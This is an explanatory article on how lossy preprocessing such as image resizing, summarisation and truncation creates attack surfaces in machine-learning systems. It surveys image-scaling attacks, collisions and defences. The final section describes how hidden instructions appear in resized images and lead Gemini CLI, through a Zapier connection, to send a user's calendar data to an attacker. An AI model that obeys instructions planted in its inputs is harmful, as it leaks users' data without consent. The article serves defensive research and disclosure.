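# Lossy compression and preprocessing as attack surfaces in machine-learning systems

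## What a lossy stage does to a model's input

A machine-learning model rarely receives an input in its original form. Software first shrinks images, cuts long documents, replaces old conversation with summaries and removes content that looks suspicious. These steps are preprocessing stages, and many are lossy, meaning they permanently discard information.

Engineers add lossy stages for sound reasons, and hardly anyone notices the loss on everyday inputs. But a stage that discards information by a fixed rule gives anyone who knows the rule some control over the model's input. A system's attack surface consists of the parts an attacker can influence. In *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) included the whole data pipeline in that surface, from the sensor to the final action, with the model as one component.

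A person who uploads or reviews a picture sees one version of it, the presentation view. The model receives another version, the model view, which is what remains after compression and preprocessing.

### One image and one long text

Scanning an A4 page at 130 dots per inch produces an image of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, when someone uploads the scan to Claude, Anthropic's language model, Claude receives none of the file's metadata, such as the date or location that a camera may store. If the file is an animation, Claude receives only the first frame.

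The system then resizes the scan to fit the model's cap on visual tokens, which every Claude model has. Claude uses one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so the scan needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Older Claude models accept at most 1,568, so the page shrinks to 924 by 1,307 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. This removes about a quarter of the pixels. Finally, the system pads the right and bottom edges until each dimension is a multiple of 28. Padding isn't lossy because it only adds blank pixels.

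Newer Claude models accept 4,784 tokens, so they receive the same scan at full size. What a model receives from a given file therefore depends on which model the developer picked. Larger images lose far more detail. A 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot reaches an older model at 1,456 by 819, with roughly one-seventh of the pixels. This downscaling happens without warning unless the developer turns on a setting that returns an error instead.

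OpenAI's image-detail parameter controls much of the resizing. On its GPT-6 Astra model, the "low" setting fits every image into 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave the scanned page about a ninth of its pixels. The "original" setting would keep all of them. OpenAI rejects some very large images, and its models do not process file names or metadata.

Long text takes a different route. Suppose an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with the help of tools, has been busy for hours. Its history holds the user's first instructions, the contents of files and pages of search results. The model can read only so much at once, a limit known as its context window, and several stages may step in before the history reaches that limit:

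- Clearing removes old material by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a stage that deletes older tool results, such as file contents, once the conversation passes a threshold.
- Compaction puts a summary in place of the older turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs", which concedes that it sometimes will. At OpenAI the result is an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a developer cannot simply open it and check what survived.
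- Truncation is the bluntest. *Class RealtimeTruncation*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, describes how the server drops messages from the beginning of the context. That is often where the user said what he wanted.

A lossy stage can start before the context window is full. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing models, one form of compaction begins by default at 90 percent of the window, according to the institute's *Compaction* page.

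### Why the stages are there

Some lossy stages are necessary because the model only accepts images up to a certain size and text up to a certain length, so larger inputs must be reduced to fit.

Other lossy stages save money. The large screenshot above uses 4,784 tokens on a newer Claude model and 1,560 on an older one, and developers pay by the token. But fewer input tokens don't always mean a smaller bill. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola compared two detail settings for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of visual questions. The model scored 65.2 percent at low detail and 79.0 percent at the automatic setting. Each question also cost more at low detail (5.1 cents against 4.5), because the model used more reasoning on the blurrier pictures. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, ran this test on a single benchmark.

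Operators add a third group of stages for defence. They may recompress every image to try to remove tiny malicious changes, or filter out anything in a web page that resembles a command.

The reasons overlap in practice. Truncation keeps a conversation within the model's limit, but developers can also set a lower limit just to control cost. According to Anthropic, compaction also helps because answers get worse as a conversation grows. An engineer's options depend on which reason applies. An engineer can remove a stage that only saves money, but if the model needs the stage, the engineer can only choose how to lose information. A defensive stage has to prevent more harm than it introduces.

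### Many inputs, one output

The stages that process an original input x before it reaches the model together form a function Φ, so the model receives z = Φ(x). In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) write Φ as a chain, Φₙ ∘ … ∘ Φ₁, in which each stage takes the previous stage's output. Φ is lossy if it is many-to-one, meaning that at least one pair of different inputs x and x′, called a collision, has Φ(x) = Φ(x′).

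The smallest useful example has two pixels. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and let a resizer halve the width of an image by averaging neighbouring pixels. The pair (100, 100) is flat grey. The pair (160, 40) is a light pixel beside a dark one, a visible edge. Yet

(100 + 100) / 2 = 100 and (160 + 40) / 2 = 100.

The resizer keeps the average of two pixels and discards their difference. Of the 65,536 possible pairs, 201 average to exactly 100, and the model receives the same input for all of them. Anyone who knows the rule can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour by the same amount, within the brightness range, without changing the resizer's output. Real resizers take weighted sums over more pixels, but Cakiroglu and colleagues still constructed exact collisions, meaning different images with identical resized versions, in the resizers of several deployed vision-language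 models, which take images and text and answer in text.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that no later step can restore information that a stage removed. If the model's answer depends on x only through z, the answer cannot carry more information about x than z does. A model that receives the value 100 may predict that the original was flat grey, and on photographs it will often be nearly right, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. But that prediction relies on patterns learned from other images, because the value 100 alone doesn't show whether this original was flat.

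Suppose two images collide exactly and the same question about them has opposite correct answers. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every model then averages exactly 50 percent on the pair. Longer reasoning, voting over many sampled answers, and an instruction to look again at the same z do not help. If a share κ of all test pairs collide, the best possible accuracy is 1 − κ/2, so one colliding pair in ten caps it at 95 percent. Only a step that goes back to the original image can help, for instance by cutting out a region and encoding it at higher resolution. The proof assumes that the model has no other access to the image, so it does not cover a system with a separate high-resolution branch that bypasses the resizer.

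The inequality also explains why people use lossy stages as a defence. When a resizer averages two pixels, it removes any alteration an attacker made to the difference between them, along with any legitimate detail there, but it keeps an alteration to their average. Much of the dispute over such defences is about whether the attacker knew which information the stage would keep.

### How an attacker can use a stage

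There are four ways to exploit a stage:

- Make hidden content appear. A large photograph looks harmless at full size and becomes a different picture when a resizer shrinks it.
- Make needed content disappear. Someone feeds an agent so much text that its summariser drops a rule the user set at the start.
- Make a checker and the model see different things. A reviewer watches a whole animation and approves it, while the model reads only the first frame.
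- Compromise the stage's own code or weights. An insider changes one setting in an image library, and a resizer that used to smooth its output becomes open to attack.

The insider example is plausible. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes downscaling attacks, which make content appear when an image shrinks, as "nearly one hundred percent effective against vulnerable preprocessing procedures". Two widely used libraries, TensorFlow and OpenCV, were then vulnerable by default. A third, scikit-image, smoothed images by default but became vulnerable if a designer turned the smoothing off. According to the paper, these attacks are trivial to detect and defend against, with limited loss of accuracy, for anyone who knows they exist.

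Three of the four ways to exploit a lossy stage require only control over an input. The fourth, compromising the stage itself, requires access to the system or its suppliers, which is harder to get but more useful to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues call tampering with a learning algorithm "logic corruption", and consider an attacker who can do it very powerful and difficult to stop. The same concern applies to any stage that is itself a trained model, such as a compressor whose weights a developer downloads from a public site.

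Disagreement between components is probably the easiest of the four to overlook, because each component may work as its designer intended. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next one acted on it. Making each model more accurate did not fix this.

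Leaking private data is a separate harm, because a stage can do it even when the model's answer is correct. A redaction tool might delete a patient's name from a record but leave a rare diagnosis and a home village, enough for a neighbour to recognise him. A summariser might copy a password into a summary that another service stores. Papernot and colleagues likewise treat confidentiality and privacy separately from integrity, which concerns whether an attacker can steer the output.

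### Attacks on the model itself

Two other kinds of attack come up constantly alongside attacks on stages.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Formally, the attacker looks for a small change r such that the model h gives a wrong label l to the altered input: h(x + r) = l. One quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method, works out for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moves each pixel a small step ε in the harmful direction:

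x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J measures the model's error. Papernot and colleagues report that a strong classifier of handwritten digits misread 89.4 percent of the images this method produced. In most real systems the attacker cannot set the model's pixels directly, so the change must survive preprocessing, and sometimes it does. In an experiment described in the same survey, Kurakin and others printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and an object-recognition model still got them wrong. The effect also survived blurring and changes in contrast.

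Prompt injection is possible when a developer puts instructions and untrusted content, such as a web page or an email, into a single prompt for a language model. If the content also contains instructions, the model may follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes this to current models, which enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

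An attack on a preprocessing stage needs no flaw in the model. *Fall of Giants* (2021) distinguishes its own attack on commercial text services from attacks on the model, because it targets the algorithms that prepare and index text before the model receives it. Attackers can also exploit the preprocessing and the model together. For example, resizing an image may reveal a written instruction that no person could see at full size, and the model may then follow it.

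### What the attacker knows, and what ordinary tests miss

An attack's success depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev, in slides for the US standards institute NIST, also lists gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. An attacker without access to the target can train or borrow a substitute model, build the attack against it and send the result to the real system. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another.

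With preprocessing, the attacker's position is usually better than these labels suggest, because the stage in front of a secret model may be public. Anthropic, for example, publishes code that computes the exact size to which it will shrink any image, because developers need it to place coordinates correctly. Cakiroglu and colleagues build their collisions from the resize configuration alone, without the model's weights or any queries. They also cite work that recovers unpublished settings through black-box queries. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system, and suggested that systems stop answering after several wrong inputs. That protection is weaker against an attacker who can practise on their own computer with the same resizer.

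For these reasons, ordinary testing is a poor guide to security. A developer typically runs a stage on normal inputs and reports average accuracy. Papernot and colleagues stress that the standard mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms also concern expected loss, which is an average over the inputs that are likely to occur. A model can have excellent average accuracy and still fail on inputs that almost never occur by chance but that an attacker can send deliberately.

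Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed collisions for one common resizing method, but among the settings they checked, the construction worked only when the image shrank by a whole-number ratio. Natural images rarely have dimensions that give such a ratio, so a large test set of holiday photographs could pass through the resizer without one such collision. An attacker can produce one by saving an image at the right dimensions.

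Adding attacks to the test is not enough if those attacks ignore the preprocessing stage. Such attacks are called oblivious. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the stage first and designs the attack around it. Evtimov and colleagues object that a fixed benchmark assumes an attacker whose abilities never change, and they cite a series of defences that scored well on such benchmarks but were then broken by people who knew how they worked.

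## How an image can change its content when it is shrunk

Image resizing is probably the lossy stage researchers understand best. A trained model has millions of weights that are hard to interpret, but a resizer is a short formula from which researchers can work out which pixels affect the result. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) used such formulas to make photographs that turn into different photographs when shrunk. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains why this works on some resizers and fails on others.

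### How a resizer computes a pixel

Suppose a model accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels and someone uploads one of 1,024 by 1,024. The scaling ratio β is the old side length divided by the new one, here 1,024 / 224 ≈ 4.57. For each pixel of the small image, the resizer finds the matching position in the large image and takes a weighted average of the pixels around it. Adjacent positions are about 4.57 pixels apart. The kernel is the rule that sets the weights, and the kernel width σ is the number of pixels it spans in one direction.

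Nearest-neighbour scaling has a kernel width of 1, so it copies only the closest pixel. Bilinear scaling normally has a width of 2 and weights the two closest pixels in each direction by their distance. Bicubic scaling normally has a width of 4.

Common libraries shrink the width first and then the height, so a single row is enough to show what happens. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, a bilinear resizer turns a row of nine pixels into two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth input pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six input pixels have no effect.

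For a whole image, the share r of pixels that a resizer uses has an upper bound:

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side uses only 50,176 of the image's 1,048,576 pixels, or about 4.8 percent. An attacker who sets those pixels sets the entire output, and the remaining 95 percent of the image can show anything. The share falls with the square of the scaling ratio, so the attacker can reduce it by uploading a larger image. At 4,096 pixels a side, the resizer uses only 0.3 percent of the pixels. For the 1,024-pixel image, the resizer uses at most 19 percent of the pixels with a kernel width of 2 and at most 77 percent with a width of 4.

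When a resizer samples an image too sparsely to capture its fine detail, the detail turns into a false pattern. Engineers knew about this effect, called aliasing, long before anyone used it to attack a model. A picket fence, for example, may become a few broad bands in a thumbnail. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem sets the minimum at two samples per cycle of the finest pattern in the image, and below that rate different originals can produce the same samples. Anti-aliasing avoids false patterns by averaging over a wider area before sampling. The averaging window, or kernel, grows with the shrinking ratio so that every original pixel contributes to the result. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker adds a fine pattern whose spacing matches the resizer's steps.

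### Hiding one picture inside another

The attacker begins with a large cover image S, which people should see, and a small target image T, which the model should receive. The task is to find a change Δ to the cover:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression adds up the squared changes to all pixels, so a small value means the altered image is close to the cover. The second requires the largest error at any pixel of the shrunk image to stay below a tolerance ε. Every pixel must also remain between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set the tolerance at 1 percent of the brightness range, about two and a half levels.

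To attack nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only has to copy the target's pixels into the positions that the resizer uses. Wider kernels take a little more work because each output pixel is a weighted sum of several input pixels. Scaling is then a pair of matrix multiplications, scale(X) = L · X · R, where L shrinks the height and R the width, and finding the attack image is a quadratic program that standard software solves routinely. To save computation, Xiao and colleagues solve it one column or row at a time, in the reverse of the order in which the resizer works. They don't need the library's source code, because they can feed the resizer an image that is black except for a white diagonal and read the weights from the output.

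In the first tests, the attack succeeded against the default resizing method in all three machine-learning frameworks tested, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. It used a 672 by 224 pixel image that looked like a sheep but became a 224 by 224 pixel image of a wolf when shrunk.

Xiao and colleagues attacked image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without knowing how any of them resized its inputs. Most image classifiers of the time took square inputs of between 201 and 300 pixels a side, and there were six likely combinations of resizing library and method, making 600 possible settings. They tested four settings at a time by hiding a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in one probe image, each visible only if the service used a particular setting. If the service reported one of these animals, they could tell which setting it used. The full search took 150 probe images and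 at most several minutes.

Once they knew the settings, Xiao and colleagues hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one a sheep or a goat with the highest confidence. Microsoft's service, which returns several kinds of description, tagged more than 60 percent of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it, and three said they were fixing it.

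The same trick worked on web browsers, which also resize images. A picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when Firefox, Chrome, Safari, Edge or Internet Explorer displayed it at a smaller size. An attacker could use this to make a scanned contract show different terms to two parties with different screens, or to make a banned picture look harmless in the version a moderation system receives.

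Cropping or filtering an image before resizing it can spoil the attack, because the planted pixels no longer line up with the resizer's steps. An attacker who knows which operation is used can often compensate. The attack also works badly with some pairs of images, such as a black target hidden in a white cover, which leaves visible dark dots.

In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind *Adversarial Preprocessing*, said that no real attacks were known (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Researchers have since attacked deployed chatbots and agents with images that reveal hidden text when resized.

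### Which libraries were exposed

For an attack to succeed, the shrunk image must match the target and the large image must still look like the cover. Xiao and colleagues mostly measured whether the model gave the wrong answer, while Quiring and colleagues also asked people what they saw.

The table gives the kernel widths found in the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0.

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
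|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | none | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

A fixed kernel width in the table is a weakness, because the resizer starts to skip pixels once the scaling ratio β exceeds it. Where the width contains β, the kernel grows with the image and every pixel affects the output. At a ratio of 4.57, Pillow's bilinear kernel spans about nine pixels, while OpenCV's still spans two.

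Caffe, which used OpenCV, and TensorFlow resized images with the bilinear method by default, so both were exposed. PyTorch also defaulted to bilinear but used Pillow's wider kernel. Developers who called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default, so they were exposed too. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* attributes Pillow's resistance to its shrinking images in several steps, but the source code suggests that the wider kernels are responsible.

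Quiring and colleagues attacked 600 photographs at scaling ratios between 2 and 10 and tested the results on VGG19, a standard image classifier. VGG19 gave almost every shrunken image the target's label, whichever library did the scaling. The lowest success rate was 87 percent, for Pillow's bilinear method.

Once the scaling ratio passed 5, the 36 people in the study missed the hidden picture in most images made to attack OpenCV and TensorFlow, but they always spotted it in those made to attack Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. These methods use wide kernels, so an attacker can control the shrunken image only by changing so many pixels that the hidden picture is visible at full size. A test that checked only the model's prediction would have counted Pillow as vulnerable.

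How well an attacker can hide one image inside another depends on both the scaling ratio and the resizer's kernel width. At a ratio of 4, a cat hidden in a cover image was invisible when the kernel width was 1. It began to show at width 2, and at width 4 the attacker had to alter every pixel. At width 1 but a ratio of only 1.3, the image was an obvious mixture of cat and cover.

These widths and defaults come from releases around 2020, and a library can change its defaults in any release. A developer can test an installed version with a method from *Downscaling Attack and Defense*. The method lights up one pixel at a time in a black 100-by-100 image, shrinks the image to 5 by 5, and records which pixels affect a given output pixel. With anti-aliasing off, each output pixel in TensorFlow depended on four of the 400 pixels it represented. With anti-aliasing on, a much wider area contributed.

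Vision-language models may be less exposed to planted pictures than older classifiers. The pipelines that Cakiroglu and colleagues audited in September 2026 resized images with Pillow and torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and none used OpenCV or TensorFlow. Pillow and torchvision both offer methods with and without anti-aliasing, so exposure still depends on which method is chosen.

### Defences against planted pictures

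Area scaling replaces each block of original pixels with its plain average. Suppose an attacker wants a block of 16 pixels, all at brightness 100, to shrink to a single pixel of brightness 160. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker raises one pixel by 60 levels. Under area scaling, the block's brightness must rise by 960 levels in total. The attacker can raise all 16 pixels by 60, but this makes the target visible in the full-size image. Concentrating the change in fewer pixels doesn't help much, because a pixel at 100 can gain only 155 levels before it is white, so at least seven of the 16 must change.

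Quiring and colleagues tried both strategies as adaptive attacks. Both produced the target's label every time but always left the target visible. The attack that concentrated its changes altered around half the pixels in most images and never fewer than 28 percent. The researchers then gave the attacker more freedom by pairing each target with the cover that already resembled it most, but the target was still visible in all 100 of the best pairs.

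They also designed an attack on Pillow that could change two pixels freely and the others by at most 10 levels. None of the 120 attempts on the bilinear method worked, and the only one of 120 that worked on the bicubic method left obvious traces.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* measured how well anti-aliasing protects against an attack that hides one picture inside another so that the hidden picture appears when the cover is shrunk. The experiment paired 1,000 photographs at random and hid one of each pair inside the other. The covers were 2,000 pixels on each side and the hidden pictures were 299, the input size of the classifier InceptionV3. The attack overwrote about 9 percent of each cover's pixels. With TensorFlow's default settings, InceptionV3 recognised the hidden picture 86.6 percent of the time and the cover 0.2 percent of the time. With anti-aliasing on, it recognised the cover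 82.1 percent of the time and the hidden picture 0.3 percent of the time.

Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 86.9 to 85.0 percent, probably because it blurs them slightly. It can also be far slower on large images, but these drawbacks seem minor for most systems.

The same experiment shows that a planted picture depends closely on the output size. VGG16, a classifier that takes 224-pixel images, never classified the hidden pictures correctly, since the attacker had prepared them for 299 pixels. But its accuracy on the cover images fell from 71.3 to 34.3 percent, because fragments of the hidden pictures ended up in its input. An attacker can also plant a separate picture for each size. One demonstration image shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 pixels and a boat at 224.

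Some developers need to keep a vulnerable resizing method, perhaps because they trained their model with it. Quiring and colleagues propose repairing the image before resizing it. Their filter replaces each pixel that the resizer will use with the median of the surrounding pixels that the resizer won't use. At a ratio of 4, the surrounding pixels come from a window of 8 by 8 pixels. This removes the planted values and gives the resizer an estimate of the cover image.

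With this median filter in place, no existing attack made the classifier output the target label. The classifier gave its original answer on at least 99.6 percent of the attacked images, whereas area scaling sometimes leaves enough of the attack to cause a mistake. On unmodified images, the filter left the answer unchanged about 99 percent of the time. A faster version, which picks a random neighbouring pixel instead of the median, changed about one in ten answers on these images with some scaling methods.

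An attacker who knows about the median filter can try to shift the median, which requires changing roughly half of the pixels in a window. In the tests, the filter withstood the attack until the attacker could change 40 percent of the pixels in each window, and changing 20 percent already left clear marks. The paper claims that the defence prevents all variants of the attack. Its experiments support the narrower claim that it prevents attacks in which the planted picture has to stay hidden from people.

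Other defences only detect an attack. Xiao and colleagues compared the spread of brightness values before and after shrinking. The similarity was 0.96 out of 1 for an untouched picture of a sheep and 0.50 for one with a wolf hidden in it. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes a related method that shrinks an image, enlarges it to its original size and compares the result with the original. An unaltered photograph comes back blurred, while an attack image comes back as the hidden target image. The planted pixels also form a regular grid, which software can detect by analysing the image's spatial frequencies.

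Comparison is harder when the attacker's target differs from the shrunk cover only in a small area. Someone who poisons training data, for example, may want to plant a small mark that the model learns to associate with a wrong answer. A person who inspects the full-size training images won't see the mark, but the model will receive it in every shrunk copy. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) tested detectors against such attacks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. They report reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole picture, even by adaptive attackers, but for small changes they claim strong performance rather than reliable detection. Detection also leaves the operator with a rejected image and no answer for the user, which is why the 2020 study preferred prevention.

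All these defences assume that the attacker wants to plant a recognisable picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) treats the resizer and the model as one system and combines scaling attacks with adversarial examples, which need only slight changes to the model's input. Suppose an image is shrunk by a factor of 4 along each side, and the attacker wants to shift one pixel of the shrunk image by 8 brightness levels. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker has to change one of the 16 corresponding original pixels by 8 levels. Under area scaling, all 16 have to change by that amount. This makes ‖Δ‖₂ four times as large, but the change is still faint to the eye. Area scaling stops planted pictures because they need large changes, so it offers much less protection against an attack that needs only small ones.

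### Different images, identical model input

Cakiroglu and colleagues exploit resizers in the opposite direction. Their tool, AliasForge, constructs collisions, which are pairs of images whose visible difference vanishes when they are shrunk. They built it to measure what models can determine about an image, but an attacker could use it to make a detail disappear.

The method relies on how resizers store their weights. Many use fixed-point arithmetic, storing weights as whole numbers with a common divisor. These resizers shrink a row of pixels by multiplying it by a matrix K of whole numbers, then dividing by the divisor and rounding. A null vector of K is a set of brightness changes v, not all zero, for which K · v = 0. Adding v to the row leaves the shrunk row identical.

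A null vector is a set of changes to an image's pixels that leaves the shrunk image the same. Null vectors must exist because shrinking produces fewer numbers than it takes in. When 896 pixels become 448, for example, there are 896 values to choose and only 448 sums to preserve. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every fixed-point downscaler has null vectors made of whole numbers, provided the image is wide enough.

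For anti-aliased bicubic scaling at a ratio of 2, the smallest is (1, −3, 3, −1). A short calculation shows why it works. At this ratio each output pixel is a weighted sum of eight input pixels, with the weights −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, all divided by 256. If the four changes fall on the middle four weights, their combined effect is

(1 × 29) − (3 × 111) + (3 × 111) − (1 × 29) = 0.

The neighbouring output pixel uses a window that starts two pixels further along, so the same changes fall on its first four weights:

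(1 × −3) − (3 × −9) + (3 × 29) − (1 × 111) = −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0.

The remaining overlaps cancel in the same way. Multiplying the vector by 20 gives changes of 20, −60, 60 and −20 levels, which are easy to see. AliasForge repeats these changes across chosen rows to draw a band. One image of a pair has two bands and the other has three, so the correct answer to a question about the number of bands differs between them. The resizer removes the third band completely. The same approach can draw shapes, such as a 3 in one image and an 8 in the other.

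The arithmetic has to be exact for the shrunk images to match. When the researchers calculated 72 patterns with ordinary fractions and rounded them to whole brightness levels, about 1 percent of the shrunk values still differed each time. A model could in principle use even that small difference to tell the images apart.

No pixel can change by more than 255 levels, so a null vector with a larger entry is useless. This limit explains why AliasForge works at some scaling ratios and not at others. For bicubic scaling at a ratio of 2, a null vector can have a largest entry of only 3. At 1.5, the smallest possible null vector away from the image's edges has an entry of more than five billion.

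The researchers applied this test to 20 bicubic resizing configurations from released models. They could construct collisions for 17, all at ratios of 2, 3, 4 or 6, and ruled the construction out for the other three, at ratios of 1.5 and 2.5. Two of those three assume image sizes that differ from the model's default behaviour, so they are weak evidence about the products as shipped. A negative result also rules out only collisions that cancel exactly. Two images could still become identical if the resizer rounds slightly different sums to the same value.

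For the main experiment, Cakiroglu and colleagues built 45 pairs: 15 for Qwen2.5-VL, 10 for LLaVA-1.5 and 20 for VisualPRM. VisualPRM was the hardest case because it receives a thumbnail and nine enlarged sections of each image, and the pair had to collide in all of them. The researchers compared cryptographic hashes of everything the preprocessing software passed on. All 45 pairs matched, and none of the 147 controls did. Some controls used patterns of the same strength that were not null vectors, and others skipped the shrinking.

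The two images in each pair received exactly the same raw score in all 18 pairs measured, eight on Qwen2.5-VL and ten on LLaVA-1.5. The scores differed in all 18 matching controls. VisualPRM returned unusable values, so its pairs have no scores. Preprocessing software from four more models produced collisions in all 24 attempts.

Area scaling does not prevent collisions, in which different large images shrink to the same small one. It does expose an attacker who plants a picture, because the attacker has to change the average of each block, and that change is visible in the large image. In a collision, the block averages stay the same and the large image is meant to look different, as in the two-pixel example in the previous section. At the whole-number ratios in the study, area scaling is equivalent to Pillow's box filter, and AliasForge found collisions for that filter at every ratio where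 it could reproduce the library's arithmetic.

Changing the ratio slightly defeats the construction for some filters. At a ratio of 3.01 instead of 3, it no longer works for bicubic scaling, but it still works for bilinear scaling with changes of a single brightness level. A collision made for one filter may also fail under another. The bicubic pattern still collides under anti-aliased bilinear scaling at a ratio of 2, but not under the box or Lanczos filters.

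Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to making these pairs. None of the 200 benchmark images in the study had a suitable size, and every affected pixel must be able to become both lighter and darker. After the researchers resized all the images to 896 by 896 pixels, they could build exact collisions on 48, and the added marks were clearly legible on only eight. Saving the finished image as a JPEG can also break the collision, because JPEG compression changes pixel values. An attacker who draws a diagram or a form from scratch avoids most of these problems.

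The surest remedy is to keep the image at its original size. If that size is within the model's limit, AliasForge cannot construct a collision. If the image must be shrunk, also sending an enlarged section helps only if the system picks the right section. On 80 colliding pairs, giving Qwen2.5-VL a closer view of the centre improved its answers on 13, made no difference on 60 and worsened them on 7.

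## Hidden instructions that appear when a chatbot or agent resizes an image

Scaling attacks on older image classifiers produced only a wrong label. Vision-language models can read text, so an attacker can hide a written instruction in an image, where earlier researchers hid a picture of a wolf. If the model also controls tools, it may carry out the instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes such attacks on six products, five of them Google's.

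### From an uploaded picture to a leaked calendar

The most detailed demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models. Trail of Bits connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to outside tools.

In the demonstration, a user gives Gemini CLI a picture that looks harmless. The system shrinks the picture before the model reads it, and an instruction appears in the smaller version. The model follows the instruction and uses Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI doesn't show the user a preview of the smaller image or ask for approval.

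Gemini CLI did not ask for approval because Zapier's default configuration at the time set "trust" to true in Gemini CLI's settings file. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, "trust" is false by default, and setting it to true skips every confirmation for the server in question.

Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark (an AI agent from another company), and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displays the uploaded image at full size, so a developer who checks the screen sees the harmless version. The report gives no success rates for any of these products, so an operator can't use it to estimate how often an attempt would succeed.

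### Matching the picture to the resizer

A planted image works only if it fits the resizing method, and the vendors of these products had not disclosed theirs. Trail of Bits therefore sent test patterns, including checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, which each resizing method distorts differently. One method might leave faint halos beside sharp edges, while another blurs the edges or turns fine stripes into broad false ones. The researchers could usually identify both the method and the software library from these distortions, and then choose a suitable attack from a prepared set.

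They also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that makes these images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. Its bicubic attack starts from a picture with large dark areas and brightens the pixels in them that the resizer weights most heavily. When the image is shrunk, the background turns red and the letters of the hidden instruction stay black. The letters contrast much less with the background at full size.

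The documentation for Trail of Bits' tool *Anamorpher* lists several limits. Some images do not work with particular versions of bilinear and bicubic resizing, partly because anti-aliasing differs between libraries. Any other change to the image may spoil the attack, and a company can alter its resizing at any time. Model responses also vary, so the documentation recommends running each example five times.

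An attacker might use trial and error to avoid the identification step. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) changed images at random, sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the changes that brought the answers closer to the attacker's goal. They report success in 87 to 91 percent of trials, but this is weak evidence because the test used only 20 images and one model, and the paper's summary gives 84.5 percent instead. One version of the attack took an average of 23.4 rounds but only 12.5 queries, even though every round requires a query. They also counted unintended classifications as successes, so the figures don't show how often the model obeyed a hidden instruction.

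### Proposed fixes and vendors' changes

Trail of Bits recommends that developers stop shrinking images and limit upload dimensions instead. If a product must shrink images, it should show the user the version the model receives, even if the product is a command-line tool. The firm advises against searching for the safest resizing method, because attacks aren't limited to the three methods Anamorpher covers.

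Its strongest recommendation is that text inside an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. A later talk by the same researchers, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), also suggested the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of approved actions.

Neither the original report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google, Zapier or Genspark. Google did comment on a different data leak in Gemini CLI, which it fixed in July 2025. In a statement reported by SC Media, it said Gemini CLI's security model centred on sandboxing, which restricts what software can do on the user's computer. A sandbox would probably not have stopped the calendar leak, because the user had already given Zapier access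 to the calendar.

Some settings now offer more protection. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the program doesn't connect to MCP servers in a folder the user hasn't marked as trusted, and it asks before running any tool there. Under Zapier's newer instructions, Gemini CLI users add the server with a command and then sign in. If that command doesn't change the trust setting, Gemini CLI's default applies and the user has to confirm tool calls. Neither change affects the resizing, so a hidden instruction could still reach the model.

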